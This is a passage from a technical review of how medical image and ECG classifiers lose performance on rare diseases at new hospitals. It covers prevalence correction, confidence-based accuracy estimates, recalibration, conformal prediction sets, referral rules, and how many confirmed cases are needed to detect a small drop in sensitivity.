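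ECG models provide a comparison in which disease rarity hardly varies. In *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022) trained two models on over two million recordings from Brazil, one on images of the ECG and the other on the electrical signal. They tested both on PTB-XL, a German dataset. The table gives AUROC in Brazil, then in Germany.

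| Diagnosis | Share in Brazil | Picture model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree heart block | 1.5% | 0.982 → 0.946 | 0.934 → 0.862 |
| Left bundle branch block | 1.6% | 0.997 → 0.997 | 0.994 → 0.995 |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 1.6% | 0.991 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.955 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.8% | 0.994 → 0.993 | 0.979 → 0.972 |
| Fast sinus rhythm | 2.2% | 0.994 → 0.991 | 0.992 → 0.987 |
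| Right bundle branch block | 2.8% | 0.994 → 0.996 | 0.987 → 0.986 |

First-degree heart block and left bundle branch block had almost the same number of cases in the Brazilian data (34,446 and 34,677), yet both models lost AUROC on first-degree block and neither did on left bundle branch block. Rarity in Germany does not explain the difference either, because the published precision, sensitivity and specificity imply that first-degree block was more common there than left bundle branch block.

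A likelier explanation is that doctors diagnose first-degree block when one interval in the heartbeat exceeds a cut-off, so mild cases look almost normal and some doctors may not record them. Left bundle branch block, by contrast, changes the shape of the beat. Slow and fast sinus rhythm also depend on cut-offs, but slow rhythm lost about 0.04 in both models and fast rhythm lost very little. Researchers could measure the interval in both datasets and check whether recordings with the same value receive the same label. If the labels match but the German dataset has more cases just above the cut-off, milder disease is the better explanation.

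Tassaddiq and colleagues' ECG results also count against the general rule, because hypertrophy was the rarest class in both datasets and its AUROC rose. Two other studies show that models can perform well at an outside hospital on uncommon diseases or small sets of classes, but neither compares losses. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.854 on 1,385 outside ECGs selected for uncommon diagnoses. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, a model had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.95 to 0.96 for each of three skin conditions at an emergency hospital that had not helped to build it.

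Having few cases of a disease in the development data can contribute to a drop in AUROC at a new site, especially when those cases are alike, but it does not reliably predict which disease will have the largest drop. A disease's rarity at the new site does not directly affect AUROC, but it makes the estimate less certain, so AUROC for a rare disease can appear to rise or fall a lot by chance.

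## Can the affected classes be found or protected with few new labels?

A disease's rarity doesn't reliably indicate whether a model will recognise it less well at a new hospital, so the hospital needs another way to find the affected diseases. Confirmed diagnoses are the most reliable way, but they take doctors' time, and a random sample of 1,000 patients contains only about ten with a disease that affects 1% of patients. Some methods use only unlabelled scans, which cost almost nothing, and others add a few labelled cases from each class.

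### Correcting for prevalence without labels

The odds correction for a single disease extends to any number of classes. Let p(i) be the share of class i in the development data, q(i) its share at the new hospital, and p(i|x) the model's probability of class i for image x. The corrected probability is:

q(i|x) = p(i|x) × [q(i)/p(i)] / Σⱼ p(j|x) × [q(j)/p(j)]

The formula multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new prevalence to the old one, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. But the hospital may not know q(i). *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) compares two ways to estimate it from unlabelled data.

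One way uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The knee model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and it flags 17% of the public hospital's patients. If q is the unknown share of infected patients, then:

0.17 = 0.80 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q)

q = 0.07/0.70 = 0.10

Solving this equation gives the hospital's true infection rate without anyone having to diagnose patients there. With more classes, there is one such equation for each class the model can predict, and solving them together requires inverting the confusion matrix. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that this works even for inaccurate or badly calibrated models under three conditions. P(X|Y) must be the same in the development data and at the new site, every class at the new site must appear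 in the development data, and the matrix must be invertible. It is not invertible if the model cannot tell two classes apart at all.

The estimate becomes less precise as the model confuses classes more often. In the knee example, the divisor of 0.70 is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With 1,000 patients, chance variation in the number flagged gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 13% for the infection rate. If the model's sensitivity were 0.30, the divisor would be 0.20 and the interval would be about 0% to 20%. Lipton and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error of the ratios q(i)/p(i) also becomes a hundred times looser when the rarest class falls from 10% to 1% of the development data, even for a perfect classifier.

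The other way is expectation-maximisation, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers:

1. Start with the development prevalence as a guess for the new prevalence.
2. Correct every new patient's probabilities using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new patients, and make this average the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

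Suppose the knee model gives a probability of 0.14 to each patient it flags and 0.0045 to each of the others, and these probabilities are correct for the clinic. The estimate of the hospital's prevalence starts at the clinic's 2%, rises to 2.8% after the first pass, 3.7% after the second and 9.3% after the tenth, and eventually settles at 10%.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on equal numbers from each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different mixtures. When one class made up 10% of the cases, both methods overestimated its share, at 14.7% with expectation-maximisation and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. Correcting the probabilities with these estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% and 93.1% respectively, compared with 94.0% when the true prevalence was used. The corrections barely changed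 accuracy when the mixture had not shifted. However, a prevalence of 10% is not especially low in medicine.

### When the appearance of a class changes too

Both methods attribute any change in the model's outputs to a change in prevalence. If P(X|Y) has also changed, their estimates can be badly wrong, especially for rare diseases. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and a new scanner lowers the knee model's specificity from 0.90 to 0.89. The model then flags 11.7% of patients, and the confusion-matrix method estimates a prevalence of 2.4%.

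The next table applies the confusion-matrix method separately to each diagnosis from the ECG model tested at Ningbo, to show how large the error can be. The estimates are calculated from Tassaddiq and colleagues' published figures, and their paper does not report them.

| Class | Share in PTB-XL | Estimated share at Ningbo | Labelled share at Ningbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.6% | 18% | 39.5% |
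| Infarction | 25.5% | 30% | 5.5% |
| ST/T change | 24.1% | 51% | 42.7% |
| Conduction disturbance | 23.0% | 30% | 29.4% |
| Hypertrophy | 12.1% | 17% | 4.0% |

The method works well for conduction disturbance, whose sensitivity and specificity changed little. For infarction and hypertrophy, it mistakes extra false alarms for extra disease. A hospital that relied on these estimates would raise the predicted probabilities of both diagnoses, although both were much rarer than in PTB-XL. (If Ningbo's doctors left some old infarctions unrecorded, the estimate for infarction is not quite as bad as it looks.)

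Expectation-maximisation also needs outputs that are close to true probabilities. Because of its weighted training, the ECG model's outputs behave roughly as if hypertrophy affected 50% of patients instead of 12%. With Ningbo's true rate of 4%, the rule turns an output of 0.50 into 0.04 if the old prevalence is set to 50%, and into 0.23 if it is set to 12%. Someone who knows the class counts but not how the training data were weighted would choose 12%.

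*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption that P(X|Y) stays the same. It splits each class into hidden subclasses and assumes that only the share of each subclass changes. This could in principle cover a specialist clinic that sees more irregular moles, because those moles look the same as before, but not a new scanner that changes how every mole looks.

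### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A hospital can also try to estimate the model's accuracy directly. If a model is well calibrated, its accuracy should equal the average probability it assigns to its top answers. But neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) compares ways to correct for this using labelled development data.

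Average thresholded confidence worked best for estimating accuracy on images from other hospitals. If the model is right on 80% of a set of held-out development images, developers find the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. If only 70% of a new hospital's images exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy there is 70%. Temperature scaling instead rescales all the probabilities, and difference of confidences subtracts the gap between confidence and accuracy found in development.

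With unbalanced classes, models tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single correction for all classes fits poorly. Li and colleagues therefore set a separate correction for each predicted class. For example, if 60% of the model's melanoma predictions were right in development, they set the melanoma confidence threshold so that 60% of those predictions exceed it.

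They trained a network on 70% of the HAM10000 skin images, used the rest to set the corrections, and estimated its accuracy on six skin datasets from other institutions. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected average confidence | 20.1 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 12.1 | 11.9 |
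| Difference of confidences | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 5.8 |

Separate corrections helped every method, but only the small gain for difference of confidences was statistically significant. Even the best average error, 5.8 points, is about as large as the typical external loss in the RAISE review. A hospital can use an estimate this rough to detect a very large drop in performance, but can't reliably detect an ordinary one.

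These corrections are also less useful for finding missed cases than the term "class-specific" suggests. They match the model's accuracy on the images it predicts to be melanoma, which is its precision. Melanomas that it calls moles count as errors among the mole predictions, where a few more errors barely change the accuracy.

The probabilities also give an estimate of sensitivity. If the melanoma probabilities add up to 100 across all images, and 70 of that comes from images the model calls melanoma, the estimated sensitivity is 0.70. But suppose a new camera makes another 40 melanomas look so ordinary that the model gives each a melanoma probability of 0.02. They add only 0.8 to the total, so the estimate falls only to about 0.69, while the true sensitivity falls to about 0.50.

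*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, a successor to the 2022 study, extends the approach to sensitivity, precision, F1 and AUROC, and averages several confidence scores. It reports a 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification tasks. But it deals mainly with acquisition shift and gives no guarantee for a class whose members the model confidently misclassifies.

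### Recalibration and new thresholds

A hospital with some local diagnoses can correct the network's outputs without retraining it. The simplest recalibration shifts the log-odds of each class by a constant until the expected number of cases equals the observed number. With 25 cases of a disease, the observed number is uncertain by roughly 39% either way, and with 100 cases by roughly 20%, so this method can't reliably recalibrate a class with only a handful of cases.

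Vector scaling is more flexible because it multiplies each class's raw score by that class's own number and adds another. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) fitted it on 200 images, about 57 of them benign. On held-out images from the development dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.029 to 0.014.

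A hospital needs only confirmed cases of a disease to set a new threshold for a target sensitivity to that disease. To catch 90% of future cases on average, a hospital with nine confirmed local cases has to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. Nine is the minimum because, with eight cases, even the lowest score is too high to guarantee 90% on average. A 95% target requires at least 19 cases.

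These minimums are enough only on average across many hospitals. With nine cases, one hospital in twenty would have a true sensitivity below 0.72. That figure rises to 0.77 with 19 cases, 0.82 with 49, and 0.85 with 99.

Thresholds for predictive values are harder to set because they depend on a few errors among the lowest or highest scores. Sadib and colleagues used 400 images, about 114 of them benign, to choose a threshold below which at least 98% of nodules would be benign. When they repeated this on five splits of the same dataset, the threshold ranged from 0.010 to 0.378.

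Finding the cases can take more work than using them. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample needs about 1,900 patients to supply 19 cases. Reading only the scans that the model flags is quicker and reveals false alarms, but every case found this way scored above the old threshold, so a hospital can't use them to work out how far to lower it. Pathology registers are a better source because they also include patients the model missed. Even with plenty of cases, neither remedy can reverse a drop in AUROC, such as the one for ST/T change at Ningbo.

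### Prediction sets

A model can return a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The usual method, split conformal prediction, gives each label a score that is higher when the label fits the image less well. A common score is the sum of the model's probabilities for that label and every more probable label.

Suppose a model gives an image probabilities of 0.60 for mole, 0.25 for keratosis, 0.10 for melanoma and 0.05 for other. Their scores are the running totals 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1. With a threshold of 0.90, the prediction set contains only mole and keratosis, so it misses the correct class if the lesion is a melanoma.

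To choose the threshold, developers calculate the score of the true label for n labelled cases and take the k-th smallest, where:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the accepted error rate, such as 0.10. If the new patients come from the same distribution as these cases, the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α.

That guarantee applies to all patients together. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease and the prediction sets miss all ten, overall coverage can still be above 90%. To protect patients with the rare disease, developers can calculate a threshold for each class from its own cases. The guarantee for each class then holds when prevalence changes, because it depends only on what cases in that class look like, P(X|Y). If P(X|Y) changes, the guarantee no longer holds unless the hospital recalculates the threshold from local cases.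 Each class again needs at least nine cases for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the only valid choice is to include that class's label in every prediction set.

### Can development data reveal which classes will fail?

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested prediction sets on everyday images. They used three families of vision-language models, which, like PathGen-CLIP, match images to written descriptions. They set the thresholds on photographs from 1,000 classes and applied them to sketches of the same classes.

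Overall coverage was 0.86, close to the target of 0.90. But 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 0.70, whereas almost none would by chance alone, and the worst class had zero coverage. With a separate threshold for each class, calculated from the photographs, the worst class still had zero coverage.

Measurements on the photographs barely predicted which classes would have low coverage on the sketches. Sharma and Dutta tried four: each class's coverage, its accuracy, the model's confidence, and the probability the model gave to the true class. The rank correlations between these measures and coverage on the sketches were between 0.06 and 0.19. Accuracy on the sketches had a correlation of about 0.7, but measuring it requires labelled sketches.

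Adding labeled sketches helped slowly. With five or fewer per class, every prediction set had to contain all 1,000 classes. With ten per class, the worst class reached a coverage of 0.41 to 0.46, and with 15 it reached 0.50 to 0.55. These figures are less discouraging for medicine than they look, because they describe the worst of 1,000 classes. With 15 labels per class, chance alone would typically give the worst of 1,000 thresholds a true coverage of about 0.62, and the worst of seven about 0.85.

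Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, reached a more hopeful result on skin lesions. They flagged fragile classes using only HAM10000, in these steps:

1. Build prediction sets on part of the validation data and measure each class's coverage on the rest, rotating the parts.
2. Flag every class with coverage below 0.90, or with fewer than ten cases.
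3. Using separate calibration data, calculate a threshold for each flagged class that should cover 95% of its cases.
4. For each new image, use this threshold or the ordinary one, whichever is more lenient.

The system also refers images to a doctor if they look too unfamiliar, and coverage is calculated only on the images it accepts. Akhtar and Tanveer tested four models on two outside datasets. Like HAM10000, ISIC 2019 contains dermoscopy images, which are taken through a skin microscope, while PAD-UFES-20 contains ordinary clinical photographs. Every class had coverage of at least 0.95 in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

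The sets were often too large to be useful. Listing every diagnosis would give perfect coverage but rule nothing out. On the clinical photographs, the sets contained an average of 4.99 of the five possible labels, and only 0.3% of all cases were accepted with a set that ruled anything out. On the dermoscopy images, the sets averaged 6.71 of seven labels, and 18% of cases received a set that ruled something out.

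### How far the two studies conflict

In both studies, per-class thresholds calculated from the development data failed to protect the worst class on outside data. Akhtar and Tanveer also tried ordinary per-class thresholds calculated from HAM10000, with a target coverage of 0.95. Averaged over the four models, the worst class's coverage was 0.81 on the outside dermoscopy images and 0.75 on the clinical photographs.

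The two studies differ on whether weak classes can be recognised in advance. Akhtar and Tanveer report coverage by class for one of their models, BiomedCLIP, using a single ordinary threshold. Actinic keratosis, a scaly patch that can become cancerous, had the lowest coverage both on held-out HAM10000 images (0.60) and on ISIC 2019 (0.21). Across the seven classes, the rank correlation between coverage in the two datasets is 0.89, compared with at most 0.19 in Sharma and Dutta's experiment. The difference is large, but seven classes and one model are limited evidence.

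A likely reason is the size of the shift. HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 both consist of dermoscopy images, so a lesion that is hard to recognise in one is probably hard in the other. A sketch removes colour and texture, which some classes depend on much more than others. Sharma and Dutta also found that a class can have low coverage without any shift. On photographs of 196 car models, one of their classifiers had an overall coverage of 0.90 but a worst-class coverage of 0.18. This kind of weakness is visible in the development data.

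Akhtar and Tanveer's coverage of 0.95 is also weaker evidence for flagging than it seems. When they protected every class instead of only the flagged ones, the prediction sets grew by an average of 0.13 labels and the worst class did slightly better. The sets were so large that the choice of classes to flag made little difference. On the clinical photographs, a competing method that doesn't protect individual classes had the same average worst-class coverage, 0.989, and sets of the same size.

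A class that is weak in the development data therefore needs extra cases and checks at the new hospital, particularly if the hospital uses similar equipment. But a class that does well in development can still fail after a large change in the images. Sharma and Dutta tested only simple measures, one at a time, and say that a combination might predict more. Until someone finds such a combination, a hospital needs local cases of every disease it must not miss.

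### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

A system can avoid some errors by deciding only easy cases and referring the rest. This needs no new labels, but the share of cases it accepts can change greatly between sites. Akhtar and Tanveer set their referral rule to refer about 5% of familiar images. On the clinical photographs, it referred 83% with BiomedCLIP and 1% with OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP. CLIP's low referral rate did not mean that it could diagnose the photographs, because nearly all the sets it returned included every possible diagnosis.

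Sadib and colleagues found a similar problem with thyroid nodules. They trained five networks on 5,000 ultrasound images and measured how much the networks disagreed about each image. Images with high disagreement went to a radiologist. For the rest, the system suggested a biopsy if the probability of cancer was high, suggested no biopsy if it was low, and referred the image to the radiologist if it was in between.

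They set the disagreement limit so that half of the development images would pass, then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another dataset. Only 126 (20.5%) passed. The system also set aside images with uncertain probabilities, so 514 (83.7%) in total went to a radiologist. It suggested no biopsy for six images. All six were benign, but that is too few to show that such suggestions are safe.

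The extra referrals were partly appropriate because AUROC had fallen from 0.938 to 0.787 and the calibration error had risen from 0.014 to 0.190. A hospital that had scheduled its radiologists using the development figures would still have been badly short of staff.

The hospital could restore the planned acceptance rate without any diagnoses by raising the disagreement limit until half of its own images passed, but this would not make the accepted answers reliable. Sadib and colleagues also applied a looser rule, set to let 80% of development images pass. It cut referrals to 63%, but only 62% of the nodules recommended for biopsy were cancerous, compared with 95% in the development dataset.

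Cancer was less common in the outside dataset (38% of images, against 71%), but that explains only part of the fall. If the system had recommended biopsies for the same shares of cancerous and benign nodules as in development, 83% of its recommendations would have been correct. Instead, it recommended biopsies for 22% of benign nodules, up from 10%, and for 58% of cancerous ones, down from 80%. The hospital could have discovered this only by checking the accepted cases against confirmed diagnoses.

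## How many rare cases does it take to measure a small drop?

Measuring a drop in sensitivity for a rare class requires enough confirmed cases. Suppose a model finds 40 of 50 cases of a rare skin cancer at the hospital that developed the model, and 38 of 50 at a new hospital. Sensitivity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.76, a difference of only two patients.

### What 38 out of 50 can show

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true sensitivity in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version, the Wald interval, often fails to do so in small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated fewer than 50 cases with high true sensitivity, and the Wald interval often captured the true value less than 90% of the time, occasionally 60% or less. Anglin was writing about models that classify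 text, but the arithmetic is the same for scans. The Wilson interval is much more reliable. For x cases found out of n, with z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of:

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

This gives 0.63 to 0.86 for 38 of 50 and 0.67 to 0.89 for 40 of 50. The 95% interval for the change between the hospitals runs from a gain of 12 percentage points to a loss of 20. The data are therefore consistent with no change, but also with a loss that would leave two in five patients undiagnosed.

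A better interval formula can't make up for too few cases. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared interval methods on 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each. The Wilson interval's advantage over resampling methods mattered only below about 25 observations. Most failures occurred on datasets with unbalanced classes. To reach similar reliability, macro averages needed about 150 observations and overall accuracy about 50.

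### How many positives a four-point drop requires

To detect a drop in 80% of studies at the usual 5% significance level, the drop has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Of that, 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the margin needed to clear it four times in five. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.76, the number of positives at each hospital is:

n = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,680

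If 1% of patients have the cancer, a study needs about 168,000 patients from each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. With 50 cancer cases at each hospital, the chance is only about 8%, and sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.55 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Fewer cases are needed if the development hospital has so many that the 0.80 measured there is practically exact. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) covers this kind of comparison against a fixed target for AUROC and calibration. Applying the same reasoning to sensitivity gives about 820 positives at the new hospital, or 82,000 patients.

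Most published methods aim instead to estimate performance precisely at the new site. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate the sample size separately for the ratio of observed to expected cases, the calibration slope, AUROC and net benefit, then take the largest. Their example model predicts which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of them do. Estimating AUROC requires 347 patients and the observed-to-expected ratio 423, but the calibration slope requires 949, of whom 408 deteriorate. With 949 patients, the confidence interval for the slope is 0.3 wide, and narrowing it to 0.2 requires 2,137.

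An older rule of thumb sets a much lower minimum. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200. In simulations of a model for blood clots in the leg, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that 100 such patients gave a narrow interval for AUROC, 0.09 wide on average, but a much wider one for the calibration slope, 0.46. With 200 such patients, the interval for the slope was still 0.33 wide. Riley and colleagues give no fixed minimum, because the number needed depends on how widely the model's predictions are spread. But 50 positives are few even for the simplest check of calibration. If the skin model predicted exactly 50 cancers and 50 occurred, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted cancers would still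 run from 0.76 to 1.32.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, add formulas for metrics that use a threshold. For sensitivity, the total number of patients is:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

SE is the standard error the researchers will accept. Whittle and colleagues suggest a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, which means an SE of 0.0255. At a sensitivity of 0.80, that requires 246 positive cases, or 24,600 patients at 1% prevalence. Even if both hospitals met this standard, the interval for the change in sensitivity between them would extend seven points either side of the estimate, too wide to detect a four-point drop.

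A hospital may not need to measure the drop so precisely if it would use the model at either sensitivity. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) includes a method based on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from collecting more data. In a COVID-19 example, this method required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

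These calculations treat the model as fixed, which suits a hospital testing a frozen model. A developer who claims that a training method loses little performance on rare diseases has another source of uncertainty, because a different sample of training patients would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate this uncertainty about the model from the uncertainty due to a limited test sample, which is the only part that testing more patients reduces. In their case study, uncertainty about the model made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score and 78% for the calibration slope.

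### The worst of ten classes

Suppose the skin model covers ten diseases, each with 50 positive cases at each hospital and a true sensitivity of 0.80 at both. The estimated sensitivities will still differ by chance. The standard error of each difference is √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20/50) = 0.08, or eight percentage points. The largest of ten independent chance losses averages about 1.54 standard errors, so the worst class will appear to lose about 12 points on average. In roughly three out of four such studies, at least one class will appear to lose ten points or more.

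Clinical trial researchers call this the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that when researchers pick a subgroup of patients because its estimated effect is extreme, the estimate tends to be too extreme and an ordinary interval around it is unreliable. For the skin model, the ordinary 95% interval for the worst class would wrongly indicate a loss in about 22% of studies. Sharma and Dutta accounted for this by simulating how far class coverage would fall by chance alone.

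The simplest remedy is to name the important classes before looking at the results. If the hospital specifies the rare cancer in advance, the other nine diseases can't affect the estimate for that cancer. A hospital that notices a bad result afterwards can collect new cases of that disease and calculate the loss from those alone. A drop that was only chance will, on average, disappear in the new cases.

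When all ten classes matter, the hospital can apply the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 then takes about 2,850 positives per class at each hospital, instead of about 1,680.

Partial pooling instead changes the estimates, by pulling each class's loss towards the average over all classes:

adjusted loss = average loss + w × (class's own loss − average loss)

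w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true losses across classes. Suppose the ten classes lose four points on average, the worst appears to lose 16, and τ is four points. If the worst class's loss has a standard error of eight points, w is 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2, and the adjusted loss is 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4 points. The adjustment would barely change the estimated loss for a class with thousands of cases.

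*SureMap* (2024) uses this approach to estimate a model's performance in subgroups of different sizes. Statisticians also use it in clinical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from repeated trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate ones. Pooling works best when the classes lose performance for similar reasons. If nine diseases are unaffected and the model recognises the tenth by a shortcut that fails at the new hospital, pooling will make that failure look milder. The hospital should therefore report the unadjusted losses too.

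### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal performance

A standard test comparing 40 of 50 with 38 of 50 gives a p-value of 0.63. With 50 positives at each hospital, however, the test would miss a real fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 about four times in five, and a smaller study would miss it more often. A developer who finds that sensitivity "did not differ significantly" therefore can't conclude from this result that the model transfers well.

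To show that performance has not dropped much, researchers have to say in advance what loss would be too large, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. They then calculate the 95% interval for the loss and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of ten points, the skin model fails this test because its interval extends to a loss of 20 points.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, used such a margin. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them. The margin was a 20% increase, according to *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported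 Mammography Screening* (The ASCO Post). *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the trial met its margin. The trial needed 105,915 women to show this because only about 175 of them had an interval cancer.

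An earlier analysis of MASAI shows why the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.052). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial's researchers reported this result as evidence that detection had not declined. Their reading was reasonable because the interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, which almost ruled out a decline. The skin model's p-value of 0.63 comes with an interval wide enough to include a substantial decline.

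The skin model misses 20% of cancers at the development hospital. A 20% relative margin would allow that to rise to 24%, which corresponds to the fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.76. The table shows how many positives each hospital needs for an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority, starting from a sensitivity of 0.80.

| Margin | No true loss | True loss of 2 points | True loss of 4 points |
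|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,570 | 6,500 | not possible |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 2,900 | 26,900 |
| 10 points | 250 | 410 | 750 |

The number of rare cases needed depends on the distance between the true loss and the margin. A generous margin allows a much smaller study, which gives developers a reason to set it too high. They should choose the margin before they see the data, based on the harm that the extra missed cases would cause.

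### Several images from one patient

The interval of 0.63 to 0.86 assumes that the 50 positives are 50 different patients. Suppose they are instead 50 images from ten patients, five from each. If the model misses one image of a lesion, it will probably miss the others too, so the images provide less information than 50 patients would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

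B is the number of images per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on images from the same patient. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the 50 images provide as much information as about 17 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few patients, which reduces the effective sample size to about 12.5. The Wilson interval for a sensitivity of 0.76 then runs from 0.48 to 0.91.

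Researchers can also resample whole patients instead of single images, an approach called the cluster bootstrap. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, a study of incidental findings on dental X-rays, calculated its intervals this way. But with few patients, the intervals can still be too narrow. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, intervals from Anglin's version of the cluster bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each person raised this to 94.7%.

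All of these corrections require a record of which images belong to which patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* used Wilson intervals but treated every image as independent, because its older data did not link images to patients.

### Enriched test sets and pooled hospitals

A hospital can test a model on 1,680 positives without running it on 168,000 patients, because sensitivity uses only the positives. It can take confirmed cases from its pathology register and add a smaller sample of other patients to estimate specificity. The RARE25 test collection, for example, had 3,232 cancerous images, but would have had only 232 at the realistic ratio of one to 100. If the images were independent, a sensitivity of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about one percentage point with 3,232 images and about four with 232.

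Jaspers and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual images, so the intervals are too narrow if patients contributed several images each. One RARE25 team reported that its precision at 90% sensitivity varied substantially between cross-validation folds. The public training data contained only 158 images showing cancer, so each of the five folds had about 32, and the three or four images with the lowest scores among them determined the threshold.

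An enriched test set distorts precision and F1, and it can also give a misleading sensitivity if the added cases are not typical. For example, a cancer centre's register may contain mostly large tumours, which are easier to recognise than the early ones a screening clinic needs to find.

Another option is to combine data from several hospitals, which Riley and colleagues suggest when one dataset is too small. For example, 34 hospitals with 50 positives each would provide 1,700. But because hospitals differ, the number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. If true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of five points, the margin of error for average sensitivity is about 2.6 points with 34 hospitals. With four hospitals contributing 420 positives each, it is more than five points, although the total number of positives is almost the same.

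A developer could use a pooled average of 0.76 to describe the model's sensitivity across hospitals, but with that much variation, sensitivity at a particular hospital could easily be 0.67 or 0.85. Each hospital still needs its own cases to measure the model's sensitivity there.

### A few wrong labels can look like a drop

Suppose the new hospital found its 50 positives among 5,000 patients, but three of the 50 don't have the cancer. Suppose also that the model still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and flags 10% of patients without the cancer. On average, it would flag 37.6 of the 47 real cancers and 0.3 of the three mislabelled patients, for a total of 37.9, which is almost exactly the observed 38. Three wrong labels could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the hospital labelled 99.94% of the patients without the cancer correctly.

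When a class is rare, mislabelling even a very small share of thousands of negatives can produce many false positives compared with the number of real ones. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease. Their simulated labelling program found every case but also labelled 10% of the other patients as ill, so the labels included 1,000 real cases and 900 false ones. A perfect diagnostic model would flag only the 1,000 real cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be 53%. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a labelling program with a specificity of 99% would have about the same effect.

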